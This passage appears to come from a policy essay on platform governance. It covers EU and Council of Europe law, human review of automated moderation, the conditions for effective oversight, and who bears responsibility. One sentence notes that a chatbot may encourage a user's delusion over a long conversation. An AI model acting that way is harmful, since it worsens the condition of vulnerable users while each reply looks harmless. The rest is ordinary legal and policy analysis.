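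The most important provision for platforms concerns scope. The Council of Europe convention applies in full to public authorities and to private companies acting for them. For all other private companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it will do so. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". Two states can therefore both comply even if one regulates feeds closely and the other does little more than issue guidance. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's coverage of public authorities and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

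Treaty records for the Council of Europe convention show that declarations so far differ. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, its 2024 regulation on AI systems, and says that other EU law may also contribute. That other law matters more for social media feeds, because the AI Act does not class ordinary feeds as high-risk.

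The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. By its second anniversary in September 2026, it had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Japan and Canada, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). But only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, so it needs four more ratifications. A signature commits a state to little beyond not undermining the treaty's purpose, so for now the convention gives the 15-year-old nothing she could use in court.

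### What EU law requires of platforms

The DSA is already in force, and five of its provisions matter most here.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires | In the self-harm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4) | All intermediary services | Apply restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights | Protects someone whose video about recovery the platform wrongly removes |
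| 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Explain the main parameters of recommender systems and any options for changing them | The terms should disclose that viewing time affects the feed |
| 34 | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million EU users | Assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact | The company must examine whether its ranking leads minors to such videos |
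| 35 | The same | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks | The company must change the ranking or find something else that works |
| 38 | The same | Offer at least one option for each recommender system that does not use profiling | The girl can switch to a feed that ignores her viewing history |

Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act covers what a platform restricts, not what it promotes. Article 27 requires platforms to describe how they rank content but not to justify it. Article 38 helps only users who switch to a feed that isn't based on profiling, so a young user is still responsible for protecting herself.

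Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act place the burden on the company. They cover systemic risks, which are serious risks that arise from the design or use of a very large service. The law sorts these into four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; and a final group that includes public health, minors and mental well-being. Companies must consider how their recommender systems affect each of these. Article 35 suggests measures such as redesigning features, adapting algorithms and adding age checks or parental controls. When companies reduce one risk, they must also consider the effect on other rights, so they cannot simply delete everything that mentions self-harm.

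This is close to the assessing and acting in the UN Guiding Principles, but the European Commission can enforce it with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The DSA is narrower in other ways. Articles 34 and 35 bind only the largest services and provide no remedy for a particular person, although Article 54 lets users seek compensation under EU and national law. The meaning of "reasonable" is also open to dispute. A company might limit the girl's feed to five such videos a day and decide that this is enough.

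The AI Act addresses manipulation more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause such harm. Both bans apply whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect.

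Each condition narrows the ban. The owner who secretly favours a candidate probably uses a deceptive technique, but it is uncertain whether a changed vote counts as significant harm. The right to freedom of opinion has no such requirement on its face, so it covers more cases. In the girl's case, the harm is plain and the ban on exploiting age looks promising, but her lawyer would have to show that the feed exploited her age rather than treating her like any other user who lingers on a video.

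### Does soft law bind anyone?

The most common complaint about the UN Guiding Principles is that companies can ignore them. *Platform Enabled Structural Harms & The Limits of the Current Accountability Regime* (Wodajo and McDonald, 2024) adds that the principles require too little of companies, mainly that they do no harm, and leave the main burden to states. Many states lack the capacity to regulate a global platform, and some are unwilling to.

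Defenders answer that non-binding standards often come before binding ones. The DSA's risk duties, passed 11 years after the UN Guiding Principles, show how law can make similar duties compulsory. The principles also cover cases where the government is itself the threat, which statutes handle badly. If a state orders a platform to hand over a dissident's messages, national law may require the company to comply, but under the principles it should still honour human rights as far as it can. A non-binding standard that every company shares may make it a little easier to refuse.

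That answer works well in the EU but poorly for a teenager in a country with no comparable law. A treaty binding platforms directly would help her. Griffin (2023), in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, cites Agnès Callamard, who favours such a treaty in an ideal world but thinks it unlikely.

### Tests made for states

Under the Covenant, states may restrict expression only by law, for a legitimate aim, and when the restriction is necessary. David Kaye, a former UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, has pressed platforms to use human rights standards in moderation. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta funds to review some of its decisions, applies the Covenant's test to posts.

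The human rights test for restricting speech can work well when applied to platforms. Suppose a platform removes a young man's video about recovering from self-harm because it shows old scars. The test would require the platform to have a published rule, in place of a law, clear enough to tell him in advance that showing scars was forbidden. Protecting other people's health is a legitimate aim, but a warning screen, or keeping the video out of minors' recommendations, would probably protect them just as well, so removing the video went too far.

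Legal scholars Evelyn Douek and Barrie Sander, both broadly sympathetic to the approach, have described where human rights law fits platforms poorly. Unlike a legislature, a platform has neither the information nor the mandate to decide what national security requires. It may also have reasons for restricting speech that a state could never use, as when a knitting forum bans politics. A court can spend months weighing one restriction, whereas a large platform makes millions of decisions a day, many of them by software.

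Griffin summarises Douek's other doubts: human rights norms are often too indeterminate to settle a case, and companies may borrow their language to legitimise decisions they would have made anyway. Douek still thinks the norms are useful because they apply worldwide, provide a shared vocabulary, help companies resist state censorship, and may be the least bad option. Sander similarly wants to adapt the standards to platforms rather than drop them.

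The test is easier to adapt to moderation than to ranking. Removing a post is a restriction, so one can ask whether it was necessary. But a feed has no neutral order to compare with, so nobody can call fiftieth place in it a restriction. The test can be applied to a demotion that penalises a post for breaking a rule, but it is little help in deciding whether replies should count five or ten times as much as another reaction. Due diligence is more useful for that choice because it examines how the ranking affects people, which requires no neutral starting point.

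### Harms that no individual can claim

Rights belong to individuals, but some harms are spread too thinly for any individual to bring a complaint. Nathalie Smuha, in *Beyond the Individual* (2021), distinguishes harm to individuals and groups from harm to society, such as damage to democracy or the rule of law. In a hypothetical election with ten million voters, a change in ranking that moved one voter in 200 would move 50,000 votes and might decide the result. Yet no voter could prove in court that she was among the 50,000, and the rest could not point to any personal loss. Karen Yeung argued in a 2019 study of responsibility and AI for the Council of Europe that a focus on individual rights can miss the cumulative effects of AI systems on the shared conditions that freedom and democracy need.

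Griffin describes leaked documents from 2021 which showed that around 90% of the "hateful" posts Facebook's software removed criticised white people, men or both. Facebook's rules, which it later changed, treated attacks on every group as equivalent, so a removal could be correct under the rules while the overall pattern was badly skewed. Appeals could not have exposed this pattern because they deal with one post at a time. They are probably also rare, as they are in the American system for copyright removals.

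Wodajo and McDonald take the objection furthest, using teenagers and self-harm as one of their examples. They argue that blaming one company isn't enough, because teenagers are vulnerable to an economic system that profits from attention and to laws that protect those who run it. They propose that companies, governments, communities and researchers share political responsibility for changing these structures. That may be a fair account of the cause, but it is less helpful in deciding who has to change the girl's feed, and a company could easily avoid its responsibility when so many others share it.

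Supporters of human rights law reply that it covers more than individual complaints. States have positive duties to create conditions in which everyone can enjoy rights, and Sander has argued for a "structural" reading of human rights law that addresses the power of platforms as well as single interferences. The Council of Europe recommendation calls for complaints by groups and collective redress. Smuha's own remedy borrows from environmental law, where authorities can act against pollution before anyone proves that it made a particular person ill. Article 34 of the DSA already takes a similar approach, requiring platforms to assess risks to elections and civic discourse without waiting for a victim.

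Griffin doubts that this goes far enough, arguing that general principles are so open to interpretation that they will seldom constrain a company much, and that the language of rights can distract from who owns the platforms and how they make money. Griffin would still use rights, which have a firm place in EU law, but pragmatically and alongside more openly political criticism.

The vagueness is a bigger problem for some harms than for others. A regulator can measure how many self-harm videos a platform recommends to 15-year-olds, and hardly anyone will defend a high number. No comparable measure exists for damage to civic discourse, and people disagree about what a healthy debate looks like. Duties that reach beyond individual victims are therefore likely to be hardest to enforce against the societal harms that prompted the criticism.

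## The case for review by a human being

Due diligence may improve a platform for millions of people, but it is little comfort to someone who has just lost their account. That person usually wants somebody at the company to understand the case and put it right. Supporters of human review want the law to guarantee this. Human review means that a person re-examines one automated decision, usually after a complaint. Human oversight is broader and means that people monitor a system and can intervene in single cases or in the system as a whole.

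### What a person can add

In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should hang for their part in it. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook. *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025) describes how Meta's software flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement. One human reviewer found that it broke the rules and another found that it didn't. Specialists then decided to leave it up, and Meta's Oversight Board agreed. Out of context, the words are a call for killings, but someone who knows Pakistani politics can recognise the rhetoric and see that a news outlet was reporting it. Still, the two reviewers disagreed, so human review doesn't guarantee the right answer.

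Software tends to do worst on material unlike its training data, such as new slang, minority languages or jokes about recent news. It can also learn prejudice from the text it is trained on. A scientist unconnected with any platform built a model to judge the tone of restaurant reviews and found that it marked down the word "Mexican", because online text often links that word with illegality. When platforms relied more on software during the COVID-19 pandemic, wrongful removals and appeals both rose, according to a European Commission assessment that Vargas Penagos cites.

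Language models now follow context far better than the software in these examples, so accuracy will probably become a weaker argument for human review. Other reasons for involving a person depend less on how often the software is right. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists the roles a person might play, and correcting errors and bias is only one of them.

A person can also stop a system that is failing. Suppose an update makes a filter treat every beach photo as pornography. An employee who sees removals jump can switch the filter off within minutes, before anyone has read the complaints.

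A human reviewer who has thought about the case can also explain why a rule covers a particular post, and the user can respond to that reasoning. Software can cite the rule, and a chatbot can write an explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with why the filter removed the post.

The argument from dignity is that people should not lose something important unless another person has considered their case, even if the software was right. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) makes a related argument about empathy, with the example of a student whose marks keep falling. A teacher who talks to the student may discover that they have an undiagnosed learning disability or look after younger siblings, and can extend a deadline. A system that only applies the marking scheme would penalise the student.

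Corrêa and colleagues also connect human oversight with accountability, since no court can hold software liable. This argument is weakened by the fact that a court can hold the company liable whether or not an employee approved the decision. Naming an employee may even help the company shift the blame.

In the remaining, more modest roles on the list, a person may slow a process down, link users to the system, stand in for human values, satisfy a regulator, or simply keep a job that software would otherwise take. Vargas Penagos cites Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, who think improving the system and giving understandable reasons matter most under the DSA. They doubt the argument from dignity because moderators work in such poor conditions. This objection is serious when a reviewer has to watch a beheading, because the review then protects one person's dignity at the expense of the reviewer's,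 but it has less force when the review concerns a suspension for suspected spam.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what role the person should play and then regulate the person and the machine as one system. The EU's laws have developed more haphazardly.

### When software decides alone

The widest rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

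The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome.

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee formally approve its software's decisions. The Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and lenders used its scores. The agency argued that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved two separate companies, but the reasoning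 may well extend to a single platform whose moderators nearly always follow a software flag.

In February 2025 the court also ruled on how much a company must explain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court ruled that people in this position can demand an explanation, in terms they can understand, of which personal data the company used and how. A complicated formula is not enough. Telling customers how much different data would have changed the result may help more. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

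Vargas Penagos argues that Article 22 covers content moderation, because a post is personal data and a removal or suspension changes the user's position under a contract. But this does not give users a right to human review before every removal. He reads the DSA as a law that authorises automated moderation and provides the safeguards through its complaint system. A platform that relied on the contract exception instead would have to offer human intervention only when a user asked for it, which could be after the software had acted.

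### When human involvement is only symbolic

Uber drivers have tested in court how much human involvement a decision needs. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal over alleged fraud, and they sued in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters. Uber replied that specialist staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not established what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and nothing indicated that they had spoken to the drivers.

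The appeal court's test is useful because it depends on what the reviewers could do and what they did. A company cannot pass it just by showing that its process includes human review after the algorithm. The company must also prove its case, which is fair because a driver cannot know what happened in Uber's offices.

The Dutch data protection authority has since reached a similar view of a larger group. In August 2026 it fined Uber €825 million over suspensions between 2018 and 2022, the second-largest GDPR fine so far, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber's software had suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for instance because they seemed to take detours to raise the fare. The authority also found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated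 Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that the case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France and that, according to the authority, Uber has since changed its practices.

Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent removals and points out that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is a reasonable argument about the size of the fine, but it doesn't help a driver who lost an income without anyone considering the case.

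### What other EU laws require

Several other EU laws involve a person at different points, depending on the type of decision.

| Law | What it covers | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | Users' complaints about moderation | Qualified staff supervise the handling of complaints, which software alone may not decide |
| DSA, Article 21 | Disputes over the same decisions | Users can turn to an independent dispute body |
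| Copyright Directive, Article 17(9) | Blocked or removed uploads on sharing platforms | A person reviews the decision when the user complains |
| Terrorist content regulation, Article 5(3) | Software that finds terrorist content | People oversee the software and verify its results |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | People who work through an app | A person must take any decision to suspend or end an account |

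The AI Act has the most detailed rule on what human overseers must be able to do, but the rule does not yet apply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In 2023 the European Parliament tried to add the recommender systems of large social media platforms to the list of high-risk uses, but the final agreement dropped them, as Vargas Penagos recounts. Moderation software isn't on the list either. The Act does list AI intended to influence elections or how people vote. That might cover a feed that a platform's owner had secretly adjusted to favour a candidate, but it is unlikely to cover one built to hold attention. The Commission can add uses to the list.

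The Platform Work Directive goes furthest in requiring human oversight. It lets software recommend that a courier lose access to the app, but a person must decide. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the courier asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These rules also protect self-employed couriers.

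However, a directive takes effect mainly through national law, and most states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had implemented parts of the directive, while Cyprus and Malta already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. As of late November, eight governments had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Germany's was one of them, although the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked for a bill in September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

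The Commission can now take the late states to court, and the court may fine them. A courier in Berlin generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on the GDPR instead.

### One suspension, from flag to court

An invented case makes the DSA's rules easier to follow. A baker in Ghent sells her cakes through a large social media platform. She posts a photo of a cake shaped like a hand grenade, which she made for a soldier's retirement party, with the caption "One left, €40, collect Saturday".

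1. **Flag.** The platform's model estimates a 97% probability that the post offers a weapon for sale. The company has set its threshold for automatic suspension at 95%, so on 1 December the software closes her account. At 90% it would have sent the post to a moderator. No EU law requires a person to look first.
2. **Notice.** Under Article 17, the platform must give her its reasons by the time the suspension takes effect, and tell her how she can contest it. "You broke our rules on dangerous goods" would not be enough, because she has to know that the problem is the cake.
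3. **Complaint.** She has at least six months to complain, free of charge. She writes that the grenade is sponge and marzipan.
4. **Human review.** Under Article 20(6), software alone may not decide her complaint. A reviewer opens the photo, notices the candles and restores the account. If the reviewer refuses, the platform must give her its reasons and tell her about outside dispute bodies.
5. **Dispute body.** Article 21 lets her choose any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. It charges her little or nothing, and if she wins, the platform pays its fees and her reasonable expenses. The platform must take part in good faith but does not have to accept the outcome.
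6. **Court.** She can sue at any stage, without trying the other routes first. A court can order the platform to restore her account and pay compensation, and the platform has to obey. She can also complain to the data protection authority that software alone took a decision about her livelihood, though the platform would probably answer that the DSA allowed it to.

The fourth step is less secure than it sounds, because the "supervision of appropriately qualified staff" required by Article 20(6) could mean anything from a moderator who studies each complaint to a manager who oversees the process. Griffin and Stallman read it as asking for knowledgeable staff who supervise and improve the system, rather than large numbers of reviewers. That may well produce fewer errors overall, but it doesn't clearly entitle the baker to have a person look at her complaint.

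A platform might let software draft the refusals and have an employee approve 40 at a time. A court applying the Amsterdam test would probably call this review symbolic. But the test comes from the GDPR, and the DSA does not specify how much a person has to do.

It also matters whether these safeguards come before or after a suspension. In countries that have implemented the Platform Work Directive, a courier gets a human decision before losing the account. Under the European Media Freedom Act, a newspaper gets an explanation before a very large platform suspends it, and normally 24 hours to reply. The baker gets neither, although her account may matter as much to her as the app does to the courier. With a competent reviewer, she could be selling again within days, but if she needs the dispute body, its decision may not come until March, too late for the Christmas orders.

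Fraudsters open accounts in bulk, and if a person had to approve every suspension beforehand, each account would stay open until a reviewer reached it. A more practical rule might require prior review only where the account holder depends on the account for a living and nothing suggests an urgent danger.

### What makes oversight effective

A symbolic reviewer protects nobody, so the case for human review depends on what the reviewer can do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that the person doing it needs four things.

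**Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch doesn't have it, and neither does someone with a stop button that doesn't work. The baker's reviewer would lack causal power if she could restore the account but the filter closed it again an hour later over the same photo.

**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and act on it. The reviewer needs to see the photo, the caption and the baker's explanation, and be able to read Dutch, but she doesn't have to understand the model's mathematics.

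**Self-control** means being able to choose a course of action and carry it through. An exhausted or bored reviewer may lack it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars, a job so uneventful that almost anyone's mind would wander.

**Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk. A reviewer who cares only about clearing the queue may refuse every complaint, even if she has the power and knowledge she needs.

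The first three conditions together are enough to make someone morally responsible for what happens, so Sterz and colleagues sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". If a reviewer lacks one of the three through no fault of her own, she can't do the job, and it would be unfair to blame her for the result.

These conditions describe the person, but an employer controls most of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, therefore addresses much of its advice to organisations. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) recommends giving reviewers as much time as the task requires. Checking that a photo shows someone driving takes a moment, but judging whether the driver is breaking the law takes longer, and content moderators often have only seconds to make a decision.

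In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants wanted a clearer idea of their role, more insight into how the AI reached its marks, and a way to contribute something that mattered.

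Staff can have formal authority to override an automated system but little freedom to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the software, but the EDPS describes how some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

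The EDPS wants reviewers to train by practising on cases the system got wrong, and to know what they are allowed to do about such errors. When there is time, an organisation can also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's output. Platforms often outsource moderation to firms whose staff watch graphic violence and child abuse, often without counselling. The EDPS treats stable contracts, fair wages and healthy hours as part of effective oversight, because poor conditions harm reviewers and make their work worse.

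Each of these points can become a question for a platform.

| What the reviewer needs | A question for the platform |
|---|---|
| Causal power | Can the reviewer restore an account herself, and what stops the software from closing it again for the same reason? |
| Access to knowledge | Does she see the whole post, the user's explanation and the reason for the flag, in a language she reads well? |
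| Self-control | How many cases does she handle in a shift, and when does she get a break? |
| Fitting intentions | Does her pay or appraisal depend on speed, on accuracy or on how often she agrees with the software? |
| Time | How long does she typically spend on a complaint, and can she take longer over a hard one? |
| Authority | Does she have to justify overturning a decision but not upholding one? |
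| Training | Has she practised on real mistakes by this system? |
| Working conditions | Who employs her, on what kind of contract, and with what psychological support? |

A platform can answer all of these questions without revealing anything that would help a spammer. Good answers would show that its reviewers have a fair chance of catching mistakes, but how many they catch would still have to be measured. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that some arrangements fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control.

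### A feed leaves nothing to appeal

Human review works best when a reviewer can uphold or reverse a single decision about one person. The baker's suspension has a date, a reason and a person who knows it happened. The 15-year-old whose feed gradually filled with videos about self-harm has none of these. She received no notice because the platform had not restricted anything of hers. Article 20 would let someone who posted one of those videos complain if the platform demoted it for breaking a rule, but it gives the girl no right to complain that the platform recommended it to her.

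Article 22 of the GDPR also fits her case badly. Official guidance requires an effect important enough to deserve attention. One more sad video hardly meets that standard, since the harm comes from the accumulation of videos. Her lawyer might rely on SCHUFA to argue that the real decision was the prediction that she wanted such videos, because everything in her feed draws strongly on it. But the platform makes new predictions every time she opens her feed, and the lawyer would still have to show which of them affected her significantly.

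Even a platform that wanted to offer human review to a girl harmed by her feed would struggle to do so. Suppose its system scores 500 posts whenever she opens the app, and she opens it 20 times a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each of those 10,000 scores would need almost 28 hours to check one day of her feed. Worse, the reviewer might find nothing to correct, because the feed was bad for her even though the system accurately predicted that she would watch the videos to the end.

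Chatbots raise a similar difficulty. A chatbot may encourage someone's delusion over a conversation of a hundred replies, none of which would look alarming to a reviewer who read it on its own.

People can still oversee such systems, but they have to examine the system as a whole rather than individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study how a system behaves over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. For the girl's feed, this could mean an employee who tracks the share of self-harm material in the system's recommendations to teenagers and can change the ranking when that share rises. The paper adds compliance oversight, in which someone checks the system against the law and can insist on changes.

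The girl has no right under Article 20 or Article 22 to demand any of this. Whether anyone does the work depends on the company that runs the feed and on the authorities that supervise it.

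## The case for placing responsibility on the organisation

A fourth group wants the organisation that designs and runs the system to bear the main responsibility, with outsiders checking its work. On a platform, that means the company and its management, not the moderators or the users. This is because a 15-year-old whose feed is filling with self-harm videos sees only her own feed, and a moderator sees only the complaints in the queue, so neither is well placed to notice that the same thing is happening to thousands of other teenagers.

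This view overlaps with human rights due diligence but does not need a treaty. It applies the everyday idea of responsibility that most people would apply to a landlord with a faulty boiler. The landlord collects the rent, can find and repair the problem, and can prevent a disaster for less than it would cost the tenants to protect themselves, although a tenant who blocks the air vent is still at fault.

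Primary responsibility means the company must act first, without waiting for a complaint, and is accountable if it does not. Under shared responsibility, each party has its own duties, and the company's may be no greater than anyone else's.

### Knowledge, control, benefit, cost and scale

A company that runs a feed records what it shows each user and what they do next, so it should know far more than any user, though only about what it has chosen to measure. In Myanmar, during the years of mass violence against the Rohingya minority, Facebook seems to have known very little. *Problem of Platform Knowledge* cites a 2018 letter to Mark Zuckerberg from civil society groups there. As far as the groups knew, Facebook had no Burmese-speaking staff to whom they could report urgent cases directly, so in effect the company waited for them to raise the alarm in English.

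This doesn't excuse Facebook, which could have hired Burmese speakers. But it does mean the premise should be that the company can find out, not that it already knows. It can learn some things, such as what a new slur means, only from other people. This reliance on others supports shared responsibility, in which the company has a duty to look and listen while users, local groups and researchers supply some of the information it needs.

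Control is a clearer reason to hold the company responsible. Evelyn Douek described Facebook's "break-glass measures" in an interview with Hendrix (2022) on the technology policy podcast *The Sunday Show*. Before some elections, and before the trial over George Floyd's killing, Facebook announced that it would slow the spread of posts and enforce its rules more strictly. No user or moderator could have done that. Platforms say that using such measures all the time would suppress more valuable speech, but Douek points out that outsiders have no data with which to check this.

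A platform company's control over the design of its system supports holding it primarily responsible for that design. Others also influence what the platform carries. Users write the posts, governments ask for removals, and during the pandemic platforms relied on the World Health Organization to say what counted as misinformation. But the company chooses whose advice to follow and what its software does with it. Mulligan and Bamberger, in *Allocating Responsibility in Content Moderation*, reject the idea that moderation is a single function, which leaves room for different bodies to answer for different parts of it.

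The argument from benefit is popular but weaker. Platforms earn money from attention, so it seems fair for them to pay for the harm that comes with it. But users and advertisers benefit too, so on its own the argument supports sharing the costs among everyone who gains. People can also do harm without making a profit. The creator of Bluesky's For You feed runs it from a living room, and lack of profit would be a poor excuse if the feed began recommending self-harm videos to teenagers. Profit is a better reason for outside checks, because a company can't be expected to volunteer changes that shorten viewing time.

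Lawyers and economists often place responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most easily. If ten million teenagers each needed a minute to find and change a setting, they would spend about 167,000 hours in total, and many would never find it. A few engineers could probably change the default within weeks. Twitter once added a prompt asking people whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it. Users could ignore the prompt, but 40% more people opened the article first, according to Twitter figures that Douek quoted.

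Preventing harm can burden users as well as engineers. A company could easily hide every mention of self-harm, but this would make it harder for people to find help. Sometimes the user can also prevent a harm more easily than the company. A recovering alcoholic can mute beer advertisements in seconds, whereas the company would first have to infer the illness, which would be intrusive. If responsibility depends on who can prevent harm with the least burden, the company should have primary responsibility for defaults and for dangers that many users share, but should share responsibility with the user where prevention depends on something only the user knows.

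The last premise is that the company alone can see harms that appear only across millions of people. Around the 2016 US election, Russian influence operations posted a lot of material that was harmless in itself, including Bernie Sanders colouring books. The problem was that the accounts worked together and misrepresented who was behind them. A moderator who saw only a colouring book would rightly have left it up. User reports don't solve this problem either. Douek notes that much of the talk before the 2021 attack on the US Capitol took place in private groups, whose members were willing to break the rules and had no reason to report each other.

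Researchers can also find patterns of harm on a platform if they have the data, and influence operations work across several platforms, so no single company sees everything. But only a company can look at its own records without asking anyone's permission. This supports giving it primary responsibility for detecting the harm, and it gives outsiders a good claim to the data they need to run their own checks.

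The case for primary responsibility therefore depends mostly on control and scale, and to a lesser extent on cost. It concerns how the system works, and gives no reason to hold the company mainly responsible for what one user writes to another.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation at the expense of the person's. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

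In 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disengaged, leaving the crew to fly the plane. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where pilots mainly monitor the automation. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. American headlines focused on the pilots. Typical reports mentioned only further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish accepts that the crew made fatal mistakes. But people are bad at taking over suddenly after hours of watching a machine, and the pilots did not design the job that required them to do so.

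A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her. The car's own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver may well have been looking at a phone, but she had not switched off the safety features.

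The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong, and the press reported a computer error. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to appear just after a sudden, widely reported event. Her argument concerns public blame, not legal liability.

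Elish's idea can fit content moderators well, though she does not discuss them. In an invented case, a contractor's employee has 20 seconds to review each flagged video. She clears one in which a man complains about his daughter's teacher. He speaks a dialect she only half understands, and her screen doesn't show the comments, where someone has posted the teacher's address. Two days later, a stranger attacks the teacher. The company announces that a moderator made an error, and the contractor dismisses her.

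The reviewer did make the decision, but the company chose the 20 seconds she had to make it, the layout of the screen, the languages its reviewers needed to know, and the ranking that showed the video to 300,000 people. Calling the outcome "human error" treats the effects of all these choices as one employee's lapse.

The fit isn't perfect, because the public rarely learns a moderator's name and is usually ready to blame the company. Moderators are more likely to take the blame inside the firm, through unreported error scores and dismissals. The EDPS warns organisations against using overseers as scapegoats in this way. If an overseer misses a critical alert, the EDPS wants the organisation to ask why the system produced more alerts than a person could manage.

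Users can become crumple zones too. Other drivers kept rear-ending Google's self-driving cars, and those drivers got the blame, although Elish suggests the cars may have been driving in ways people didn't expect. A platform that answers complaints about a teenager's feed by pointing to its parental controls shifts the blame to her parents in a similar way.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

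A law that requires a human overseer can make this problem worse if it doesn't address whether the overseer can do the job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child protection.

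| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | An agency can escape the rule by adding a token human |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Wisconsin's rules on risk scores in sentencing | People often override software for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual remedies, such as explanations, often fail |

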